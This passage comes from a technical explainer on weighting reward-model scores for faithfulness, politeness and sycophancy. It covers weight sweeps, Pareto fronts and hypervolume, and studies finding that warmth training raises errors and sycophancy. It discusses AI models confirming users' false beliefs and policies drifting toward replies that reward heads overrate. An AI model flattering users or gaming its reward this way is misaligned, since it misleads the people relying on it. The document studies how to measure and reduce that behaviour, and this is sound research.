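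Trying to reduce sycophancy within a single model, through system prompts or by shifting its internal state, had the same effect. Drops in deference to users correlated with drops in deference to reliable sources at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments didn't train on a reward penalty, but it suggests that the easiest way for a policy to avoid a sycophancy penalty is to defer less to everyone, including reliable sources.

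Removing only the sycophancy from a model that also changes its beliefs too little in response to evidence could make its answers less accurate. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' beliefs after seeing evidence with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. When a model's belief had moved too little towards a claim, sycophancy usually brought it closer to the Bayesian one. The paper treats this as two errors partly cancelling, not as better reasoning.

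Every candidate penalty therefore needs the same check as the sycophancy head, with users who are right and users who are wrong, both with and without supporting evidence. If raising w₃ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the model's acceptance of users' false beliefs by 20 points and of their true beliefs by 2, most developers would accept that trade-off. If both acceptance rates fall by 20 points, the head is detecting agreement instead of sycophancy, and it needs better training pairs before changing the weight will help.

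## Sweeping the weights and reading the Pareto front

Comparing two sycophancy penalties tests a single change to the weights. A weight sweep tests a grid of weights, and can show how much politeness drops, if at all, with each gain in faithfulness.

### Re-selecting from one pool of replies

With best-of-N, a sweep takes little more computing than testing one setting, because neither the replies nor their scores depend on the weights. The developer can proceed like this:

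1. Collect several hundred test prompts, including some in which the user is right, some in which the user is wrong, and some with no stated belief.
2. Sample N replies to each prompt, score every reply with the three heads, put the scores on a common scale and store them.
3. For each combination of weights, recompute the combined scores and keep the top reply to each prompt.
4. Judge the selected replies with separate measures of quality, and average the results for each combination.

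Only the ratios between the weights affect best-of-N, so the weights can be set to sum to 1. Three weights in steps of 0.1 then make 66 combinations, of which 36 give all three qualities a nonzero weight. Steps of 0.05 make 231. With 500 prompts and 16 replies to each, the language model writes 8,000 replies and the heads score each one once. The 66 settings require 33,000 selections, which a laptop can make in seconds. There are at most 8,000 replies to judge, and usually far fewer because different settings often select the same reply.

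The heads that select replies in a best-of-N sweep shouldn't also be used to evaluate them. Plotted on the heads' own scores, the sweep looks flawless by construction, because raising the weight on faithfulness while keeping the ratio of the other two weights fixed can never lower the average faithfulness score of the selected replies. This holds even if the faithfulness head measures something else entirely. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) left best-of-N out of one of its main comparisons because the same scores were used to select and evaluate the replies, which gave best-of-N an unfair advantage over every other method.

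The developer can measure faithfulness with the claim-by-claim check from the labelling stage, and politeness with ratings from the intended users. To measure sycophancy, the developer can count how often the selected replies confirm false beliefs and how often they accept true ones. A rating of usefulness, which no head measures, is also worth adding.

Neighbouring settings differ little, so the results need confidence intervals. If a setting confirms users' false beliefs on 20% of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 points. The difference between two such settings has a margin of about 5 points if they are treated as separate samples. But both settings choose from the same pools, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. If the outcomes differ on only 50 prompts, and the new setting is better on 35 and worse on 15, it leads by 4 points with a margin of 2.7. That lead is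 probably real.

The best of 66 settings will also look better than it is, because its lead is partly luck. Choosing the setting using half the prompts and reporting its results on the other half removes this bias.

### Repeating the sweep at several N

A larger pool gives the weights more to choose from, but it also moves the selected replies further from what the language model usually writes. Zhou and colleagues take a formula for this drift from earlier work on summarisation:

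drift = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The drift is the KL divergence from the starting model, calculated as ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 16 it is about 1.84. The formula doesn't include the weights, so all 66 weight settings have the same calculated drift at a given N. If the language model often repeats the same reply, the true drift is smaller.

The last column of the table assumes that 5% of the language model's replies to a prompt are courteous corrections.

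| N | Drift | Chance that the pool contains a courteous correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 56% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96% |

A developer who samples 64 replies to each prompt can test all four values of N on the same data by using only part of each pool. At N = 1 the weights have no effect, so those results are the baseline. If the heads' scores keep rising with N while the separate measures level off or fall, selection has started to favor replies that the heads overrate.

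Best-of-N reaches only a small part of the range that training can. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues' trained policies had drifted by about 15. By the formula, best-of-N would need around nine million replies per prompt to drift that far. Best-of-N results are therefore a good guide to selection but a weak predictor of how a heavily trained policy will behave.

### Four replies and one adjustable weight

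This invented example uses new scores for the replies about the clinical trial. It leaves out sycophancy so the trade-off fits on a two-dimensional graph. A fixed reference set determines the scale, so adding another reply won't change the existing scores.

| Reply | Faithfulness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 2 | −1 |
| Vague hedge | 0.4 | 0 |
| Warm agreement | −2 | 2 |

Let w be the weight on faithfulness and 1 − w the weight on politeness. The combined scores are

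blunt correction: 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

vague hedge: 0.4w

warm agreement: −2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 4w

The blunt correction and the warm agreement tie when 3w − 1 = 2 − 4w, which gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43. The warm agreement scores higher below that weight and the blunt correction above it. At the tie, both score 0.29 and the hedge scores 0.17. The hedge scores higher than the blunt correction only when w is below 0.38, and higher than the warm agreement only when w is above 0.45, so it never outscores both.

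Yet neither of the other replies is better than the hedge on both qualities, because the blunt correction is less polite and the warm agreement is less faithful. The minimum rule, which scores a reply by its weakest quality, picks the hedge because it scores 0, while the blunt correction scores −1 and the warm agreement −2. A weighted sum wouldn't pick the hedge even with a finer grid of weights.

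Suppose a larger pool also contains a courteous correction with a faithfulness of 1.2 and a politeness of 1. Its combined score is 1 + 0.2w.

| w | Blunt correction | Vague hedge | Warm agreement | Courteous correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.08 | **1.20** | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | **1.08** |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **1.10** |
| 0.8 | **1.40** | 0.32 | −1.20 | 1.16 |

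The courteous correction wins for every w from 0.24 to 0.71, and it beats the hedge on both faithfulness and politeness. Much of the apparent conflict between the two qualities arose because the pool lacked such a reply. When the pool had only three replies, a small change in w around 0.43 switched the selection between a rude correction and a polite falsehood. With the courteous correction included, the developer can be quite wrong about w and still select a good reply.

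If a sweep shows a harsh trade-off, it makes sense to improve the pool of candidate replies before adjusting the weights further. Sampling more replies helps, and so does asking the language model to write some as courteous corrections. If it still produces none, the language model itself may need training.

### Dominated points, the front and the hull

One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of replies that no other reply dominates. All three original replies were on the front before the courteous correction was added. The courteous correction dominates the hedge, so the hedge is no longer on the front. With three heads the front is a surface, and the developer reverses the sycophancy axis so that higher is better on all three axes.

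The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. A weighted sum can only select points on the part of the hull that faces the better scores. In the example, the straight line from the blunt correction to the warm agreement has a faithfulness of 0.67 where politeness is 0. The hedge has a faithfulness of 0.4, so it lies inside the hull. It would win at some weights if its faithfulness were above 0.67.

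Points on the line correspond to mixtures of responses. A system that gives the blunt correction two thirds of the time and the warm agreement one third of the time averages 0.67 on faithfulness and 0 on politeness, so its average scores dominate the hedge's. But one user in three would be left believing the wrong figure. Average scores don't show such failures, so a plot of them should also include the rate of serious errors.

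In a full sweep, each point on the plot is the average over all prompts for one setting of the weights. These averages usually change more smoothly than the choice for a single prompt, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that evenly spaced weights still tend to give unevenly spaced points. If the results jump between two neighbouring settings, the developer should test more weights between them.

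*Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related training problem. A fixed weighted sum scores each candidate on its own and generally favours one trade-off, so repeated samples may not cover the front. The proposed method rewards each candidate for how much it increases the hypervolume of the model's existing samples.

### What hypervolume measures

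Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of points dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. With two qualities it is an area. Take a reference point with a faithfulness of −3 and a politeness of −2. Measured from there, the blunt correction is 5 to the right and 1 up, the hedge 3.4 and 2, and the warm agreement 1 and 4. The area is

(5 × 1) + (3.4 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 10.4

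Each term adds only the region that earlier terms did not cover. Without the hedge, the area would be 8. Adding the courteous correction raises it to 14.4, and the hedge then adds nothing.

The choice of reference point can decide which set of replies looks better. With the reference point above, the courteous correction alone covers a hypervolume of 12.6, while the blunt correction and the warm agreement together cover 8. If the reference faithfulness is −12 instead of −3, the courteous correction covers 39.6 and the other two cover 44, because a very low reference gives extreme scores more weight. Published studies choose this point in different ways, so a hypervolume of 0.9 in one paper can't be compared with 10 in another.

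Hypervolume can also summarise a sweep of the reward model itself. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adjusts a reward model by giving it example comparisons, some favouring an answer and others a refusal. A higher share of examples favouring an answer made the reward model more accurate on requests that should be answered and less accurate on those that should be refused. More examples increased the hypervolume. With three heads, the developer can adjust the reward model without examples by changing the combination weights. The developer can sweep these weights over the crossed pairs and measure how often the combined score ranks each kind of pair as intended, before sampling any new replies.

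### Choosing and reporting an operating point

An operating point is the setting a developer chooses. This hypothetical sweep holds the sycophancy weight at 0.3 and shifts the remaining weight from politeness to faithfulness.

| Weights (faithfulness, politeness, sycophancy) | Replies with every claim supported | Replies that users rate as courteous | False beliefs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 70% | 95% | 19% |
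| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 82% | 94% | 11% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 88% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 91% | 89% | 4% |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 92% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 91% | 71% | 4% |

The first change in the weights raises faithfulness by 12 points and lowers politeness by 1. The next two raise faithfulness by 6 and 3 points and lower politeness by 2 and 3, and the one after that raises faithfulness by 1 point and lowers politeness by 9. The fourth row is the knee of the curve, the point after which further gains in faithfulness suddenly come with much larger losses in politeness. The fourth and fifth rows both dominate the last row, so no one should choose the last row.

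A knee is a useful place to start, but its location depends on the units. If the developer replaced the share of courteous replies with an average rating from 1 to 5, the knee could move. Its location also doesn't reflect harm. A hospital might accept losing 9 points of courtesy to gain 1 point of faithfulness, provided the gain was real.

A safer method is to set the most important limits first, then choose the best setting that meets them. If the developer will accept a model that confirms at most 5% of false beliefs, the last three rows remain, and the fourth row gives the most courteous replies. But its 4% rate is only ten replies out of 250 false-belief prompts, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%. The developer needs to test more prompts before promising to stay under 5%.

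A report of the chosen setting should give the details needed to reproduce it, including the language model, the weights, the scaling constants, N and the sampling temperature. It should also show each measure separately, with its interval, next to the results for N = 1 and neighbouring settings. If small changes in the weights give much worse results, the setting may fail when the prompts or the language model change.

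### Training one model for each weighting

Best-of-N generates N replies for every answer it gives. A trained policy generates only one, but a sweep then requires training a separate policy for each weighting. The standard approach, called MORLHF, trains each policy with reinforcement learning on its weighted sum of the scores.

Zhou and colleagues made each run cheaper with MODPO, which extends direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. It treats β × ln(reply's probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model) as the reply's score, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between two such scores. MODPO also takes account of the qualities that the raters in that dataset weren't judging. With politeness labels and a faithfulness head, the loss is

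loss = −ln σ( (β × D − w_F × G) / w_P )

D is the difference between the two logarithms, preferred reply minus rejected reply. G is the same difference in faithfulness scores, and w_F and w_P are the weights on faithfulness and politeness. With three heads, the sycophancy term would go beside the faithfulness term, with its sign reversed.

Suppose raters find the warm agreement 3 points more polite than the blunt correction on the Bradley–Terry scale, and it is 4 points less faithful. With both weights at 0.5, the average loss is lowest when (β × D + 2) / 0.5 = 3, so β × D = −0.5. The policy therefore learns to favour the blunt correction, even though nearly all the politeness labels favour the warm agreement. The two replies' combined scores also differ by −0.5 at w = 0.5 in the earlier table.

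On a safety task, each MODPO run took 4 hours of GPU time, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. At those rates, six weightings would take 24 hours instead of 83, and a full grid of 66 would take 264 instead of 911. On question answering, each MODPO run took 9.4 hours, compared with 34 for reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues compared the fronts most carefully on the safety task. They used two large reward models in place of human raters, both to label the training pairs and to judge the trained policies. MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's, generally better on helpfulness but slightly worse on harmlessness. Under a stronger penalty for drift, MODPO's lead grew, but its policies had also drifted a little further. In a second test with human labels, GPT-3 and GPT-4 judged the replies, and MODPO's front was marginally better. MODPO also led on question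 answering, but there the evaluation used the same scores as the training.

### Training one model with adjustable weights

One way to cover many weightings with less compute is to train a single policy that takes the weights as part of its input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe one version, MO-ODPO, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. For each training prompt, the method draws random weights, writes them at the start of the prompt and samples two replies. The preferred reply is the one with the higher weighted sum of reward model scores, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO. After training, a developer can change the balance by changing the weights in the prompt.

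Gupta and colleagues tested 11 weightings on two tasks, one balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and the other balancing a summary's quality against whether the source text supported it. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of three of the four other methods. The fourth, which trains a separate model for each quality and averages their parameters, scored higher at the extremes but gave worse trade-offs in between. A separate language model judged 1,000 replies per comparison in both orders, and MO-ODPO won 3 to 15 points more often than the others.

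The result depends on how the method draws the weights during training. On the helpfulness task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summary task, drawing mostly balanced weights made the policy respond in nearly the same way whatever weights the prompt specified. When *Which Preferences to Train On?* reproduced MO-ODPO with a different model and a less resource-intensive form of training, the fronts stayed collapsed. Gupta and colleagues had used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all its parameters, so the method may need more training than a small project can manage.

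*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, which also writes the weights into the prompt. During training, it more often samples the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. The table compares it with earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, with hypervolumes averaged over five runs.

| Method | How it covers different weightings | Graphics-card hours | Hypervolume |
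|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Trains 11 separate policies | 101.9 | Not in the five-run comparison |
| Rewarded Soups | Averages the parameters of two specialist models | 18.5 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups | Does the same with specialists trained on mixed rewards | At least 18.8 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Writes target scores into the prompt | 20.1 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | Puts the weights into the model's adapters | 20.4 | 7.72 |
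| MAESTRO | Writes the weights into the prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 |

When reward models not used in training re-scored the same replies, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Rewards-in-Context had apparently overfit to the reward models it was trained with, and a sweep scored only by those models would have missed this.

On summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. There was little trade-off because the scores for summary quality and faithfulness were nearly independent and many settings dominated others. Gupta and colleagues used the same public set of Reddit posts and found that quality and source support traded off against each other. Their support score was higher for short summaries, while their quality score was higher for comprehensive ones. Whether faithfulness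 appears to trade off against quality can therefore depend on which reward models are used.

### Range is different from quality

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) trains one adapter for each quality. The weights set how much of each adapter goes into the model when it writes a reply, and they also combine the rewards used in training. The table compares this method, LambdaMix, with writing the weights into the prompt. Both used a 9-billion-parameter model and 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

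| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |
| Settings that no other setting dominates | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Difference between highest and lowest average helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Reversals | 1 | 5 |

A reversal occurs when a quality's average score falls after its weight goes up. Reversals make the weights hard to use, because a developer who asks for more faithfulness may get less. When only the adapters or only the reward weights varied, the policy was almost unresponsive, and its helpfulness range was below 0.14. Hypervolume stayed around 0.80 in both cases, so a policy can have a decent hypervolume even if it barely responds to the weights.

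On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, a method that routes between specialist adapters had a much wider range of accuracy than LambdaMix with a 27-billion-parameter model (0.77 against 0.48), but a lower hypervolume (0.823 against 0.890), because the extra range was mostly towards lower accuracy. *One Model for All* (2026) also argues that when the goal is control, higher rewards aren't always better outcomes. If a developer asks for less politeness, a reply with a lower politeness score may be the right one.

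Smooth averages also don't guarantee that individual replies change smoothly. Karouzos and Aletras show one prompt about manipulative marketing at three weight settings. As the weight moved from harmlessness to helpfulness, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. Anyone selling an adjustable model should check individual prompts as well as the Pareto front.

Some of the reported improvements are very small. In a task that removed personal clues from comments, LambdaMix beat a specialist model on both measures, but the scores for removing clues, 0.4595 and 0.4505, differ by only one comment out of 111. The hypervolume results are more convincing because LambdaMix beat the other adjustable models on the first two tasks with all four language models tested. The routing method did better than LambdaMix with one of those language models.

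LambdaMix needed one training run and 32,000 sampled replies, while five specialist models needed five runs and 160,000 replies to cover five fixed weightings. All of its tests used two qualities, so its performance with three is unknown.

### Overriding objections and adding directions

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that a weighted sum can get stuck where the gains on some qualities cancel the losses on others. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily reduces the objection of a quality that would lose from a change if the others would gain enough. It multiplies the loss by

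2σ(−S/τ)

where S is the combined gain of the other qualities and τ sets how sharply the method reacts. When S is zero the loss counts in full. As S grows, the loss counts for less and less.

On one safety dataset, the method's hypervolume was about 32% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context. With both qualities weighted equally, a language-model judge gave its replies an average of 7.49 out of 10. The runner-up, a model trained on only one quality, got 7.13, and the best of the other methods that balance both got 7.03. Scores for individual replies varied, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, but with around 500 test prompts the margin of error on each average is only about 0.2, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

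The method looks risky for faithfulness, though. Suppose that reinforcing the warmly agreeing reply would gain 2 on politeness but lose 1.5 on faithfulness and 1 on freedom from sycophancy. With equal weights the sum is −0.5, so training discourages the reply. With τ at 0.5, the method counts only 39% of the faithfulness loss and 66% of the sycophancy loss, so the total becomes +0.75 and training encourages the reply. Tan and colleagues expect this discounting to fade as training settles, but a developer who wants faithfulness to come first should exempt it from the discount.

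Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats each quality as a direction in the space of the model's parameters. Training finds one direction for helpfulness and another for verbosity, using an approximation in which small changes to the parameters add up. The developer then sets the balance without further training:

adjusted parameters = starting parameters + (a × helpfulness direction) + (b × verbosity direction)

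In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, this gave smoother fronts than adding together the changes from ordinary DPO training. It also degraded less when b was as high as 5. But the test used only 100 prompts, and its measurements were unstable. The ordinary DPO model with a = 1 and b = 0 appears in three of the sweeps, with helpfulness scores of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3. These scores should be nearly identical, but they differ by almost 20 points, which is more than most of the differences between the two methods. Running one setting twice takes little extra compute and can catch such problems in any sweep.

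For a product with one intended balance, the best-of-N sweep followed by a single training run is cheaper. An adjustable model is worth its extra complexity when different users need different balances, for example when a clinic wants brisk replies and a public helpline wants gentle ones. The developer should then limit which weights users can set. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could turn down harmlessness, and with three heads they could also turn down faithfulness.

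## How far honesty and courtesy conflict in measured behaviour

Faithfulness can fall in a sweep as the politeness weight rises even if honesty and courtesy don't conflict. The language model may rarely write courteous corrections, or the politeness head may be rewarding agreement. In a single reply, honesty and courtesy are usually compatible, since thanking someone for checking a figure doesn't make the correction less accurate. But researchers disagree about whether training for warmth makes a model less accurate on average.

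### Training models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 public ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. It then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewrites and tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

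The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors in the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
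| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. But warm models' error rates were about 7 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy can explain only part of the increase.

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Reply length explained little of the warm models' increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests,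 except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

"Warmth" in this study means much more than politeness. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) call for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, and the style of someone writing to a trusted friend. A politeness head that rewards validation would push a policy towards this persona. One that scores only courteous wording would push it less far, and the study doesn't show whether this smaller shift would also cause errors.

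### Errors without warmth

The direct, concise replies in the cold control may have protected the models from damage that ordinary replies would have caused. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* by training three models on the original replies from 15,870 conversations in the same public collection. The models had about 8 billion parameters each and came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers also trained the models on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the topic.

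The table shows the average change in score across the three models, in percentage points. MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked neutrally.

| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
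| MASK (honesty) | −3.3 | +5.0 | +20.3 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance on the first three tests about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the single questions used in the tests. The MASK averages hide large differences between models. Training on the original replies lowered DeepSeek's score by 26 points and raised Qwen's by 32.

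The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The cold control covered only larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama 8B's loss of general knowledge suggests. The warm replies, unlike the originals, had also been through a rewriting model, which might have improved them in other ways.

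A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the concern about warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one always warm and the other with a tone suited to the task, such as firm with mistaken users and warm with people seeking emotional support. Scores on trivia, misconceptions and medicine stayed within 4 points of the original models' scores, but honesty scores on MASK fell.

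| Model | Original | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

MASK has only 125 questions, so the 7-point gap between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance, but the gaps of 15 and 29 points for the other two models probably aren't. The models seem to have retained the information but become less likely to state it under pressure. The varied replies may have helped because they included firm corrections rather than because they were less warm overall. A builder could test this by adding courteous corrections to the training data before reducing the politeness weight.

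Shi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to raising a politeness weight. In a single reinforcement-learning run, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for empathy, along with reply length and quality. Its average score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92. MASK honesty fell from 26% to 20% and TriviaQA accuracy from 35% to 29%, while mathematics and TruthfulQA scores stayed the same. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because it comes from one run and the fall on MASK is only about eight questions.

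Prompting models to be warm, instead of training them to be, gave inconsistent results. With the warmth instructions as a system prompt, GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, but its MASK score rose from 12% to 44%. The study accepted only exact matches on TriviaQA, so some of the fall may come from correct answers that were marked wrong for their chattier wording. The same prompt lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 74.3% to 57.9% but raised its score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it organise its reasoning.

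Small courtesies may do less harm to honesty than a warm persona. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reports that when OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025, with remarks such as "Good question", the company said, without giving figures, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

### A mathematical model of polite speech

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model's choice of words to estimate how it balances honesty and kindness. They apply Yoon and colleagues' 2020 theory of polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would rate one star out of five. The baker asks how it tasted, and the speaker chooses from eight descriptions (four words and their negations).

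The theory gives the speaker three goals: to be informative, to be kind, and to appear to strike a certain balance between the two. The total utility of a description is

U = (ω_inf × U_inf) + (ω_soc × U_soc) + (ω_pre × U_pre)

where the ω terms are the weights on the three goals, and

- U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating from the description.
- U_soc is the average rating that the listener would infer, because a higher rating is nicer to hear.
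- U_pre is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the balance the speaker wants to project. The theory calls this balance φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

The speaker chooses each description with probability proportional to e^(α × U), where a larger α means the speaker picks the best option more consistently.

In this invented example, the true rating is one star and the speaker wants to appear both honest and kind. The last three columns give the total utility under different weights, listed in the order informative, kind and appearance.

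| Description | U_inf | U_soc | U_pre | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.22 | 1.2 | −1.61 | **−0.22** | −0.77 | 0.78 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.20 | 2.2 | −0.51 | −0.79 | **−0.52** | 1.59 |
| "Amazing" | −4.61 | 4.8 | −2.30 | −3.43 | −2.51 | **3.15** |

A speaker who mainly wants to inform says "terrible", and one who mainly wants to please says "amazing". A speaker who cares strongly about appearances favours "not amazing", which hints at the truth while showing some tact. With an α of 4, the speaker with the middle set of weights would choose "not amazing" over "terrible" by about 2.8 to 1.

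Murthy and colleagues infer a language model's weights from its word choices. They count which descriptions it chooses for each star rating. They also ask it yes-or-no questions about whether each description fits each rating, which gives the description's literal meaning for that language model. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate which values of φ, α and the weights make the observed choices most probable. This resembles fitting combination weights by logistic regression, except that the data are one speaker's word choices instead of raters' preferences.

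In the original study, people who wanted to be both informative and kind used indirect descriptions such as "not amazing" for bad work. Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a moderate amount. A little reasoning raised φ, a measure of how much concern for information the models' choices conveyed, by 0.23 on average. A moderate amount had no clear further effect. Prompts to be informative or kind changed the models' choices much more than similar instructions had changed people's.

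When told to make someone feel good, the models put more weight on appearances and less on information, and φ fell sharply. This matches Murthy and colleagues' prediction that a sycophantic speaker would try to seem kind while giving little weight to truth or actual kindness. However, they produced the pattern by instructing the models, and haven't yet tested the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

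They also tracked the weights during preference training. In eight runs, they trained Qwen 7B and Llama 8B with either DPO or PPO, on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF generally to more on kindness, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the training method. Qwen stayed more informative than Llama throughout.

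A builder can therefore use early checkpoints to see where a politeness weight is pushing the policy. A weight chosen for one starting model needs to be tested again on another.

The theory can't show that honesty and courtesy must conflict, because the task makes speakers trade one against the other. None of the eight descriptions lets the speaker say that the sponge is dry but the icing is excellent. Much of the apparent trade-off may come from the lack of such an option, as in the four-reply example.

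### Separate directions inside the model

If false agreement and pleasant wording depended on the same internal feature, no choice of weights could separate them. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for sycophantic agreement, deserved agreement and praise (see the first section). In the revised version of their paper, they report how much shifting the internal state along each direction changed the intended behaviour and the other behaviour it affected most. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the network's layers.

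| Direction | Qwen3 30B: intended / other | Llama 3.1 8B: intended / other |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Deserved agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The behaviours were less clearly separated on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions. Before any intervention, the 30-billion-parameter model accepted users' false claims in about half of its replies to these questions. Shifting along the direction for sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour.

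This suggests that a sycophancy penalty can reduce false agreement without removing deserved agreement or praise. But none of the three directions represents courtesy, and the evidence on praise comes from compliments the researchers added to simple replies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work had not divided sycophantic agreement into subtypes.

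Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that efforts to reduce sycophancy also reduced deference to reliable sources, which seems to indicate the opposite. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because a direction learned from labels that mix several behaviours tends to shift all of them together. How well the behaviours can be separated may therefore depend on the labels as much as on the model.

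How far honesty and courtesy conflict also depends on which model the builder starts from. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the internal direction for warmth with the one for complying with harmful requests. The two overlapped strongly in Llama 3.1 8B but only slightly in the Mistral and Qwen models, though the analysis was exploratory. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters with different levels of agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. The conflict is common in these models, but the exceptions suggest that it isn't inevitable.

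### Friendliness, agreement and trust

Even if a model can separate courtesy from agreement, users may react to the two in combination. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and either adopted the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated its authenticity from 1 to 7.

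| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Perceived authenticity predicted trust. One plausible reason for the difference is that agreement combined with praise looks like a sales technique, while agreement in a neutral tone looks like an independent judgement.

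The effect was small. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the evidence is stronger for the combined pattern (p = 0.033) than for either comparison alone. The complimentary chatbot's instructions included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", so its tone already contained some agreement. Because the topic has no single correct answer, Sun and Wang measured reactions to shared opinions, not to false claims.

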